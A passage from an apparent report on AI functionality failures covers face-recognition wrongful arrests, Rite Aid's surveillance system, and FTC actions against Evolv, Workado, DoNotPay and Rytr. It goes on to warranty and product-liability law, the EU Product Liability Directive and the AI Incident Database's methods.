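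Error rates also still differ between groups. *Face Recognition* (Grother, June 2026) gives results for one algorithm at a threshold meant to allow three false matches in 100,000 comparisons. Among men aged 20 to 35, it wrongly matched pairs of Poles about once in 24,000 comparisons and pairs of Ghanaians about once in 1,550. In one NIST example of searches, the false positive rate for West African women was about 19 times the rate for East European women, even though the gallery held fewer than half as many West African women. Another algorithm kept every group's rate within three times that of East European women, so buyers can choose one with smaller gaps.

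### Bad photographs and large galleries

Grother, who works on NIST's tests, says a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the gallery being searched has a photograph of the person that is not too old, and the image is of adequate quality and has not been manipulated. Even then he makes exceptions, including for twins.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) explains that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Police often can't meet these conditions, because crime-scene images come from ceiling cameras and passing phones. Grother shows that an image of 32 by 24 pixels can score high against a stranger, which can do more harm than a search that finds no match and only wastes an officer's time. Raji and colleagues note that when New York's transit authority tried the technology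 on drivers crossing a bridge, it reportedly had a 100% error rate, and the authority went ahead anyway.

The age of the software also matters. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily, but two from 2014 failed. A police force with an old contract may be using software closer to the 2014 algorithms, much as some hospitals kept version 1 of Epic's sepsis alarm.

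Then there is the size of the gallery. If the software wrongly matches two strangers with probability f, and the comparisons are independent, a search of N strangers produces at least one false match with probability

1 − (1 − f)^N

If f is one in a million, the chance of a false match is about 0.05% for a gallery of 480 people, 2.5% for 25,000 and 63% for a million. A false match is practically certain for 12 million, so operators of large systems have to set a much stricter threshold. The formula is only a guide because, as NIST points out, some algorithms do not treat a search as a series of separate comparisons.

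Investigators often use no threshold, so the system lists the most similar faces in order, perhaps eight of them, for a person to review. If the culprit is not in the gallery, it still lists eight people, all innocent of that crime. This is a reasonable way to generate leads, provided everyone remembers that the software always produces a list.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole five watches, worth about $3,800, from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police searched about 49 million photographs for a match to a dim still from the shop's video. The photograph on Robert Williams's expired driving licence ranked ninth in the results, and the examiner judged it the best match. DataWorks Plus, which supplied the system, had built it with algorithms from NEC and from ROC, then called Rank One Computing, so fixes to Microsoft's or IBM's algorithms would not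 have helped.

A detective put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams. Her choice added little to the software's match, because the software had selected a face that resembled the man in the video and she was confirming that resemblance. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams on his lawn in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

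Williams sued in 2021 with the ACLU's help. In the meantime, Detroit police repeated the mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that in 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking and detained her for 11 hours, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. As in Williams's case, a witness had picked her from a photo line-up after a face-recognition search.

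Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000 and new rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years. Police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition result. They must have independent evidence linking a person to the crime before putting that person in a photo line-up because of such a result. Officers must also be trained on the technology's errors, including its higher error rates for people of colour. The line-up rule is the important one, because a ban on arrests based solely on the software would have allowed Williams's arrest.

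New York's police had no such rule, though they already treated a match as a lead and not as grounds for arrest. They still arrested Trevis Williams (no relation) for indecent exposure in April 2025, after a search using an image from a grainy video returned his photograph and the victim picked him from a line-up. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone records put him miles away. He spent more than two days in jail. In a case made public in March 2026, police in Fargo, North Dakota, used face recognition to link Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, to bank fraud. She spent more than five months in jail in 2025 before bank records showed that she had been at home in Tennessee.

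The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States as of March 2026. The count is a minimum because a suspect may never learn that software produced the lead, and someone who pleads guilty to a lesser charge won't be included. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches that led to an arrest. Better algorithms should reduce these mistakes, but the wrong matches they still produce can look more like the culprit and so be more convincing to a witness.

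### Rite Aid

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to alert staff when a suspected shoplifter entered one of its shops. False matches led staff to follow customers, search them or tell them to leave, and one of those they searched was an 11-year-old girl.

Few customers are on such a list, so many alerts are false even when the software is accurate. If one customer in 1,000 is listed, and the software misses 3% of listed people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, about half its alerts concern the wrong person. Rite Aid's system did much worse. It generated thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator. One entry on the list set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles.

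In its complaint of December 2023, the Commission alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or asked whether its suppliers had. One supplier's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. Rite Aid also allegedly let staff add poor images to the list, gave them little training, and did not track how often alerts were wrong. The Commission said false matches were more common in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and described the system as a pilot in a limited number of shops.

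The order banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them. If the company later used a similar biometric system, it would have to test the system before deployment and at least once a year after that, in conditions close to those of actual use, and check whether errors differed by race or sex. It would have to stop using any system whose risks it could not control. A good score in NIST's mugshot test would not have satisfied these terms, because conditions in a mugshot studio are very different from those in a shop doorway.

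The standard is sensible, but it bound only Rite Aid, which closed its last shops in October 2025. Other retailers can take the order as a warning of what the regulator might demand of them. The Commission also acted late. Rite Aid had switched the system off in 2020, around the time Reuters published an investigation of it, so the reporting helped customers more than the order did.

### What outsiders could not reach

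Anyone could open a Rekognition account, so the ACLU could test it at little cost. Clearview AI, which many US police forces use, does not offer accounts to the public. NIST has tested Clearview's algorithm because the company chose to submit it. However, NIST receives prototypes, which may differ from the product a police force uses, and its results do not certify that a product is fit for use.

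Even with full access to the software, outsiders would not know which images officers submit, how far down the list of matches they look, or what they do next. Williams's lawyers obtained those details by suing, and the Commission obtained Rite Aid's by investigating. The Detroit settlement also requires the police to audit every case since 2017 in which they used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, which researchers could not have done with test photographs.

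## A weapon scanner sold to schools: false-advertising law and compensation

Unlike Amazon's face-recognition software, a walk-through weapon scanner is hard for outsiders to test. Schools usually commit to one for several years, and they depend heavily on what its maker tells them. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, of making false claims about its Evolv Express scanners, which were then in more than 800 US schools.

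According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Evolv's Express scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects hidden on people who walk through it. Evolv advertised that visitors would not have to stop, take off coats or backpacks, or empty their pockets. The FTC alleged that Evolv also promised schools that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

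These promises are hard to keep all at once. The customer chooses the scanner's sensitivity, and a higher setting catches more knives but also stops more people carrying laptops, binders and water bottles. A detection rate therefore means little unless the seller also gives the false alarm rate at the same setting.

### The longer report

In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested Express at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. Evolv released a favourable 25-page report on the test in 2022 and called it validation by a "fully independent third party". Evolv had paid for the report, and its executives could edit the findings, according to Louisville Public Media's *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS’ new weapons detectors* (2023). Ferguson adds that the FTC accused Evolv of helping to design the experiment and of working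 with the center to remove negative results.

A 52-page version became public in autumn 2022, after somebody mistakenly released it to IPVM, a company that reports on security equipment. Express had detected most guns but only 58% of knives, and it had missed two very small handguns, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*.

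A BBC article republished by MyJoyOnline gives what looks like the same result as a miss rate. Express missed 42% of large knives in 24 walk-throughs, which would be ten misses. With so few attempts, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 39% to 76%. The test was too small to show how many knives would get through at a school, but it was large enough to contradict a promise to detect all weapons.

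### The stabbing in Utica

In March 2022, the school board in Utica, New York, spent $3.7 million on Evolv scanners for 13 schools. On 31 October, a student brought a knife into Proctor High School and stabbed another student, Ehni Ler Htoo, in the head, neck, shoulder, back and hand. The knife was seven inches long according to the FTC, and nine according to Gizmodo.

Officials then made the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half of all unarmed students set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 students, one of them carrying a knife, would have to search about 500 students every morning to find the knife, half as many as if it searched everyone. In 2023, Evolv introduced another setting to catch more knives, but told customers that the setting would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that they might need more staff. Evolv also suggested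 conveyor belts for diverting harmless items, which made the system more like the metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

Blad (2023) reports that Utica's leaders regretted the purchase within a year and decided to phase the scanners out. NBC Chicago found two more stabbings at schools that had bought Evolv's system, in Columbus in 2023 and Buffalo in 2024. In Rockford, Illinois, where the district spent more than $2.5 million, the scanners found five knives, but laptops repeatedly set them off. These reports don't establish a miss rate, because nobody knows how many knives get through a scanner without an attack afterwards.

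The cause of the failure in Utica is also in dispute. Htoo sued Evolv and its contractor in 2023 for misrepresenting the product, but he also sued the school district and the city, alleging that staff and police had not operated the scanners properly. The district then made its own claims against Evolv, according to IPVM's *School Responds, Sues Evolv*. The missed knife alone does not show whether the scanner was unable to detect it or was on the wrong setting.

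### A month in the subway

In summer 2024, New York's police tried Express for a month in the city's subway. Their 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives but no guns. If each knife set off one alarm, about 9% of the alarms were correct, or less if some of the knives were legal to carry. The scanner flagged about 4% of people without a weapon, much less than the 50% in Utica. The two places may have used different settings, and subway riders probably carry different things from schoolchildren.

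*FTC Cracks Down on AI-Powered Weapons Scanner Maker for Misleading Claims* treats the trial's finding no guns as a failure to detect them, but there may have been none to find. The trial could not measure how many weapons the scanners missed, because the police had no count of the weapons carried by people the scanners let through. Sending testers with known weapons through among ordinary passengers would have measured this. The subway was also an odd place for the trial. IPVM reported that, in the same month the mayor announced the plan, Evolv's chief executive had told investors about problems with using the scanners in subways.

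### What makes a claim deceptive

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their decisions. The customers here are school administrators, and a promise to detect all weapons is plainly material to someone buying a weapon scanner.

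The FTC doesn't have to show that the seller knew the claim was false or meant to deceive. The law is meant to protect buyers, and an honest mistake misleads them as much as a lie does. Vague praise, such as calling a product the best of its kind, usually doesn't count as deceptive because reasonable customers don't take it as fact.

A seller who makes a factual claim also implies having a reasonable basis for it. A company that advertises 98% accuracy without having tested its product therefore breaks the law even if the figure later turns out to be right. This makes the FTC's job easier than an outside auditor's. The FTC can ask Evolv for the tests behind its claims and judge whether they are good enough, without establishing exactly how many knives Express misses.

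The FTC's complaint against Evolv had two counts of deception, one about the scanner's performance and the other about the supposedly independent report. The second count did not depend on the detection rate, since Evolv would have misled its customers about the report's independence even if Express had caught every knife.

A practice can also be *unfair* without any false claim. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC needed this rule for its Rite Aid order because the misidentified shoppers had not relied on any promise about the system's accuracy.

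### What Evolv had to do

Evolv agreed to a settlement without admitting or denying the allegations, and a court entered the order on 5 December 2024. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the terms, which bar Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs, test results or its use of AI unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Such evidence must come from objective work by qualified people, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. The order did not require Evolv to improve the scanner or commission a new test, so the company can comply by limiting its claims.

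In *SecurityInfoWatch's Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry (2024)*, Evolv's interim chief executive said the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". The order does leave the scanner on the market. But the complaint alleged that Express, at average settings, failed to detect guns and knives reliably, an allegation about the scanner's basic function.

Evolv paid no fine or refunds. For decades the FTC had obtained refunds by suing under Section 13(b) of its statute, which lets courts issue injunctions. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that courts can use this section to restrain future conduct but not to order payment for past violations. The FTC can still seek refunds in other ways, but they are slower or apply only to certain violations. For ordinary deception, it generally has to win an administrative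 order first, then go to court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This second step requires additional proof, because a claim can be deceptive regardless of what the seller knew or intended.

The settlement gave some schools a right to cancel instead. The right covered schools and districts that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023, but excluded any that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added more after using their first ones for over 45 days. These exclusions make some sense if the aim was to help customers who had relied on the advertising rather than their own experience, but they left out most of Evolv's school customers. The dates also appear to exclude Utica, whose board bought its scanners in March 2022.

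Two of the five commissioners disagreed about whether even this was legal. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that the FTC was rewriting contracts that had no cancellation clause, and that this amounted to refunding future payments. By that reasoning, she wrote, the FTC could undo a car buyer's extended warranty by calling the remedy an injunction. Ferguson replied that the order only stopped Evolv from collecting future payments under contracts it had won by deception. A true cancellation, or *rescission*, would also have returned what schools had already paid, which the order did not do. Ferguson's distinction seems sound, but it also shows that the FTC could do little for schools that had already paid.

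Five of the 65 eligible customers cancelled, giving up 24 scanners, according to Evolv (2025). The company presents this as a sign of satisfaction, and it is some evidence of that. The eligible customers owed about $10.5 million in future payments as of mid-2024, an average of roughly $160,000 each, so they had good reason to leave if they thought the scanners were useless. But a school that cancelled would have needed a replacement, and a school that has never had a stabbing can't tell from experience how many knives its scanner misses.

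### Other claims about AI

The FTC used the same rules against sellers of software. Workado advertised a detector as 98% accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that the detector's model had learned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. Its accuracy on non-academic text was about 53%. The detector may have worked well on academic writing, but Workado sold it for a different use.

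According to the FTC, its head of consumer protection said Workado's detector "did no better than a coin toss", which may be unfair. The FTC's analysis describes the 53% as accuracy on AI-generated text, which would make it the detector's sensitivity. If the detector flagged only 1% of human texts, it would be far better than a coin toss, but if it flagged them just as often as AI texts, it would be worthless. Without a figure for human writing, nobody can tell which is true. Either way, the detector was not 98% accurate for its customers' texts.

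Under the FTC's final order, Workado must have evidence for its claims, keep that evidence and notify eligible customers. Unlike Evolv, it must also post a description of the evidence on its website. Workado paid no fines or refunds for its first false claim, but a company that violates such an order can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

DoNotPay did pay $193,000 in its settlement with the FTC. It had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", software that could supposedly replace a human lawyer for tasks such as writing legal documents. The FTC alleged in September 2024 that the company had never tested whether the software's output matched a human lawyer's work, and that it had not employed lawyers to check it. The order, which became final in February 2025, also required DoNotPay to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. A company can agree in a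 settlement to pay money that the FTC might not have won in court.

The table compares these cases with that of Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant.

| Company | Product | FTC's main allegation | Payment to FTC | Status of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv | Weapon scanner | False or unsupported claims about detection, and a misleading account of a test | None | Court order, December 2024 |
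| DoNotPay | "Robot lawyer" | No testing against the work of human lawyers | $193,000 | Final, February 2025 |
| Workado | Detector of AI-written text | 98% accuracy claimed, about 53% on non-academic text | None | Final, 2025 |
| Rytr | Writing assistant with a review generator | Tool could produce false customer reviews | None | Final, 2024; set aside, December 2025 |

### The Rytr reversal

Rytr's assistant had a feature for drafting reviews and testimonials. In a 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the feature could turn a few words of input into a detailed review containing facts the user had not supplied. The order banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews. The commissioners had approved the case three to two, with Ferguson and Holyoak opposed.

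Ferguson became chair in January 2025. That July, President Trump used his AI Action Plan to direct the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel those that unduly burdened AI innovation. Rytr's order was the first to be set aside under the plan, according to Inside Privacy. The FTC made the decision on 22 December by two votes to none. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) reports that only two of the commission's five seats were filled at the time, both by Republicans.

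The FTC gave a legal reason as well as a political one for vacating the order. It concluded that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation, and that a service isn't illegal just because someone might misuse it, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). People can also use a writing assistant for honest reviews and correct any made-up details before posting. If potential misuse made a service illegal, the makers of nearly every general-purpose AI model would be liable.

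There are reasonable objections to setting the order aside. A tool that adds invented details to a review does little to help an honest customer, and the order did not affect the rest of Rytr's software. The statute also covers practices that are "likely" to cause substantial injury, so the FTC can act before any injury occurs. Hogan Lovells, in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, interprets the decision as a sign that the agency will now want evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair. That would make it harder for the agency to act early against a faulty system used on people who were never promised anything.

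The decision has much less bearing on false claims about performance. Rytr's tool apparently did what its maker offered, so the dispute was about misuse, not a functionality failure. Ferguson supported the case against Evolv "in full", and the FTC approved Workado's order unanimously while he was chair. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, alleging that the company had made deceptive claims about how much its customers could earn with its conversational AI. Under the new administration, the FTC took a narrower view of what AI companies owe to third parties but still required them to tell their own customers the truth.

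### State attorneys general

State attorneys general enforce their own consumer-protection laws, which are often broader than the federal one and may allow penalties for a first violation. In April 2024 the Massachusetts attorney general advised companies that they could break state law by supplying an AI system that was defective or impractical for its advertised purpose, or by misrepresenting a system's reliability.

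Texas brought an early case of this kind against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, meaning that its summaries almost never contained serious fabrications. The state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces settled in September 2024, denying wrongdoing and paying no penalty. It agreed that if it advertised such figures, it would either explain how it defined and calculated them or have an independent auditor check them. The definition matters because a company can greatly lower its rate by counting fewer errors as "severe".

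### Who compensates the injured

In the largest settlement of the Evolv affair, the company agreed to pay $15 million to investors who alleged that it had misled them about its products' effectiveness and its revenue. It expects insurers to cover $14.3 million, according to its quarterly report of August 2026. The court provisionally approved the settlement in April and scheduled a final hearing for 24 September, according to *Evolv Technologies Holdings, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*, a page by the investors' lawyers, Kessler Topaz. Evolv's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $90.1 million, 40% more than a year earlier.

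An injured student has to sue for compensation. In March 2025 someone stabbed 14-year-old Serenity Baker to death at a middle school in Killeen, Texas, that had an Evolv system. Her father has dropped his claims against the school district but not against Evolv, according to KXXV's *Wrongful death lawsuit dropped against Killeen ISD, continues against Evolv Technology*. His claims against Evolv include breach of warranty, product liability, negligence and fraud. In Tennessee, a student injured in a shooting at Antioch High School has brought similar claims against Omnilert, which sells a different AI gun-detection system, NewsChannel 5 reports.

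*Warranty* law treats some of a seller's statements as part of the contract. Under the commercial code that nearly every US state has adopted, a factual promise about goods can be an express warranty even if the seller never uses the word "warranty". If Evolv told a school that Express would detect all knives, and the school bought it partly for that reason, the school could claim damages when the scanner missed one. The law also implies a warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller knows that the buyer needs them for a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's expertise, they must be fit for that purpose too. This is close to the intended-use half of the definition of a functionality failure.

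Sellers can disclaim implied warranties in the contract. Software companies routinely do, including one of Rite Aid's suppliers. A student also isn't the buyer, and states differ on whether someone outside the contract can enforce its warranties. New York's law extends warranties to anyone the goods could reasonably be expected to affect, if that person is physically injured, so it might help Htoo.

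*Product liability* doesn't depend on a contract. In most states, a maker is liable for injuries from a defective product, and the injured person may not have to prove carelessness. The defect can be a manufacturing fault, a bad design or inadequate warnings. To prove a bad design, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. A lawyer for a stabbed student could point to an ordinary metal detector, which would probably have sounded for a seven-inch steel knife. Evolv could reply that metal detectors cause long queues and are a different kind of product.

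The claimant must also show that the defect caused the injury, even though an attacker inflicted it. The Killeen lawsuit could fail on this point because it alleges both that Evolv's technology was prone to missing weapons and that the system was not functioning at the time. If the scanner was switched off, its ability to recognise a knife made no difference, and the claim would depend on who was responsible for keeping it running.

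### Is software a product?

Evolv's scanner is a physical machine, so nobody is likely to dispute that it is a product. Whether software alone counts as one has been uncertain for decades, because US product-liability law developed around tangible things and courts were reluctant to make people strictly liable for ideas. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two readers who became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, because the information in a book was not a product. But other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, because pilots use them more like a compass than like a book.

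In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court considered a risk score that New Jersey judges used when deciding whether to release people before trial. A woman alleged that a man released because of the score had murdered her son. The court held that the score was not a product under New Jersey law because it was neither tangible nor distributed commercially. The same reasoning would make it harder for anyone harmed by a public agency's flawed score to bring a product liability claim, however badly the agency had tested it.

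More recently, judges have looked at what each part of the software does. In 2023 a federal judge in California, handling lawsuits over social media and children, examined features such as parental controls one by one and refused to decide whether whole platforms were products. In May 2025 a Florida judge took a similar approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other courts may find such decisions persuasive but don't have to follow them. Juries have also held a carmaker partly liable for crashes involving driver assistance, though there was never any doubt that a car is a product.

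Product liability also doesn't cover most purely financial losses. A school that wasted $3.7 million on scanners, or a company that paid for Workado's detector and got bad results, would have to rely on warranty, contract or fraud claims.

### The new European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether it comes in a machine, as a download or as an online service. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and those already on the market by then stay under the old rules, which date from 1985.

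A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented it, how people could be expected to use it and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, as a weapon scanner's is, courts must also consider any failure to do so. A maker can't reduce its liability to the victim merely because a third party, such as an attacker, also helped cause the harm, and it can't exclude its liability by contract.

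Software makers can also be liable for some defects that arise after a product goes on sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist at that point. It can't use that defence if the defect came from an update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

Claimants in Europe have often found it hard to get a company's internal documents. Under the directive, someone who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. In the United States, both sides can usually demand documents once a lawsuit begins, so the rule would add less there. The rule wouldn't necessarily have helped Erin Ralph, who wanted Acclarent's evidence before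 deciding whether to sue.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the court must presume the defect in certain cases:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- An obvious malfunction during normal or foreseeable use caused the harm.

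Another presumption is meant for complex products, including AI. If proving the case is excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. A victim could therefore win without identifying the faulty line of code or the missing training data, which helps people harmed by systems they can't inspect. The maker is in a much better position than the victim to look for a defect, though it might object that it could have to pay for one that nobody ever finds.

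The presumption about mandatory safety requirements will be less useful at first, because claimants might have relied on breaches of the AI Act's high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed. The European Commission has also withdrawn a companion proposal that would have made it easier to sue over AI under national rules on fault. The withdrawal leaves a large gap, because the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. People who lose only money, like many of those wrongly accused by Michigan's fraud detector, cannot claim under it.

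## The AI Incident Database: public records of failure

Journalists, lawyers and researchers uncovered most of the failures described so far, usually one case at a time. The AI Incident Database collects published accounts of such failures and gives each incident a number, so that people who build or buy AI systems can look up what has already gone wrong. Sean McGregor began work on it in late 2018, with help from the Partnership on AI, an organisation that technology companies fund. A separate body, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it.

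The AI Incident Database took aviation as its main model. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, argues that much of commercial flying's safety comes from shared records of what went wrong. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The records cover incidents as well as accidents. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns them.

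Better aircraft and training also reduced deaths, so the records explain only part of the decline. When an airliner crashes, expert investigators examine the flight data and the wreckage, and the aviation database stores their findings. The AI Incident Database mostly stores news articles, and nobody investigates incidents on its behalf.

McGregor's other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which assigns a number to each publicly disclosed security flaw in software. A shared number lets people discuss the same flaw even if they disagree about how serious it is.

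McGregor describes how a company might use the database. A social network is about to launch automatic translation, and its risk officer searches for "translate". In one result, a platform had translated a user's "good morning" as "attack them", and the user was arrested. The company can't prevent every mistranslation, but it can label the text as machine-translated.

### From a news report to Incident 1695

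On 14 August 2026, Australia's public broadcaster, the ABC, reported that an AI scribe had falsely recorded that a patient named Rebecca Green used illegal drugs. She had agreed to let the scribe transcribe her first appointment with a urologist. The AI Incident Database added the article on 18 September as the first report on Incident 1695.

An entry starts with a link to a public report. Anyone can submit a link through a form, and the editors also look for cases themselves. The database stores the report's text, author, source and publication date, along with the date of the incident and the name of the submitter. An editor decides whether the report describes an incident and, if so, whether the database already has it. Each new incident gets a number, and the editors list the organisations that developed and deployed the system if the reports identify them.

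McGregor at first left incidents untitled, because accounts change as people learn more and the Partnership's members would have struggled to agree on the wording. Incidents now have titles, but the editors hedge them. In the title of Incident 1695, for example, the scribe "reportedly" added the claim about drugs.

If another news outlet covers the same event, an editor attaches its article to the existing incident number. Recognising that two articles cover the same event can be hard. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline referred to 54 workers receiving treatment and another to 24 going to hospital. Both figures could be right, but an editor has to realise that they refer to the same accident.

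Russo and colleagues built a tool that compares a new report with existing incidents and ranks the most likely matches. They used 815 incidents with 3,805 reports. Comparing full descriptions as well as titles improved the rankings by 15 to 25 percentage points. But the tool produces a ranked list even when the report concerns a new event, so an editor still has to decide whether any of the matches is right.

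### What counts as an incident

Two other large repositories collect similar reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to find and group news stories. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) relies on human editors and accepts submissions from the public. These two repositories and the AI Incident Database all use different definitions.

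| Repository | What it calls an incident | Near misses | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated | Count as incidents | 1,597 incidents in July 2026 |
| OECD monitor | An event, or series of events, in which AI leads to harm to health, infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | Listed separately, as "hazards" | About 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026 |
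| AIAAIC | A sudden event that becomes public and causes, or could cause, harm | Count as incidents | At least 1,478 entries in 2026 |

How a case is classified depends on the definition of an incident. The AI Incident Database recorded an incident when Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights without hitting anyone, but under the OECD's definition this would be only a hazard. Michigan's fraud detector made false accusations for two years, which fits the OECD's "series of events" better than AIAAIC's "sudden" event, although AIAAIC also accepts controversies.

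The word "alleged" matters most because it lets the database record a possible failure while the cause is still in dispute, and that dispute may last years. Donna Fernihough's stroke after sinus surgery is Incident 1528, although nobody has established that TruDi's AI contributed to it. A strict reading of the OECD's definition would exclude the case until somebody did. The database's looser wording also means that its total is partly a count of allegations.

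The OECD monitor's total is much larger, but it is an even less reliable count of failures. According to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the monitor added about 330 reports a month in 2025. An AI model writes the monitor's explanations of why a story is an incident or a hazard. The monitor lists a story from 2 December 2026 in which Elon Musk warned that AI could lead to human extinction, although no product had failed.

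The OECD also uses its definition in a common framework for reporting incidents, published in 2025 as a benchmark for countries and industries. Sidhu and colleagues point out that laws tend to define narrower categories, such as "serious" incidents, because the definition determines what a company must report.

### Sorting by cause and by harm

The database hosts several taxonomies, some of causes and some of harms, because its users look for different things. An engineer wants to know why a system failed, while a regulator or an insurer may care more about who got hurt and how badly.

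The *Goals, Methods, and Failures* taxonomy deals with causes. It records what the system was for, what technology it used and what technical fault led to the failure, and it marks each label as "known" or "potential". The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has a simpler causal taxonomy, which classifies problems by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they arose before or after deployment.

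The harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has happened from harm that may happen. MIT also sorts incidents by type of risk, into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

Green's case shows why causes are harder than harms to classify from a news report. The ABC wrote that AI was "not always hearing things correctly", but also that the scribe was "making up" the claim. The fault lies in the speech recognition if the software transcribed a word wrongly, but in the model that wrote the notes if the transcript was correct and the model added the drug use. A better microphone would not help in the second case. Telling the two apart would require the recording, the transcript and the notes. Green's distress is an intangible harm. The harm would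 become tangible if a doctor later withheld a treatment because of the false entry and she suffered as a result.

Sidhu and colleagues say that no taxonomy covers the whole database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported that 214 of more than 750 incidents had CSET labels and 188 had Goals, Methods, and Failures labels. Outsiders have labelled more incidents. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) sorted all 874 incidents in the database in January 2025, using categories of failure it drew from developers' concerns. MIT's AI Incident Tracker applies both MIT taxonomies to incidents from the database. These labels make the records easier to search, but they can't supply causes that the news reports left out.

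Taxonomies also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy based on methods from before transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

### Growth without a failure rate

The database grew by 83% in a year and a half, from 874 incidents in January 2025 to 1,597 on 27 July 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incidents from May to July 2026, up from 109 in the previous roundup for February to April. By 19 September, the incident numbering had reached 1697.

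As with the FDA's reports about TruDi, a rising total doesn't show that failures are becoming more common. The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = uses × failures per use × share of failures recorded

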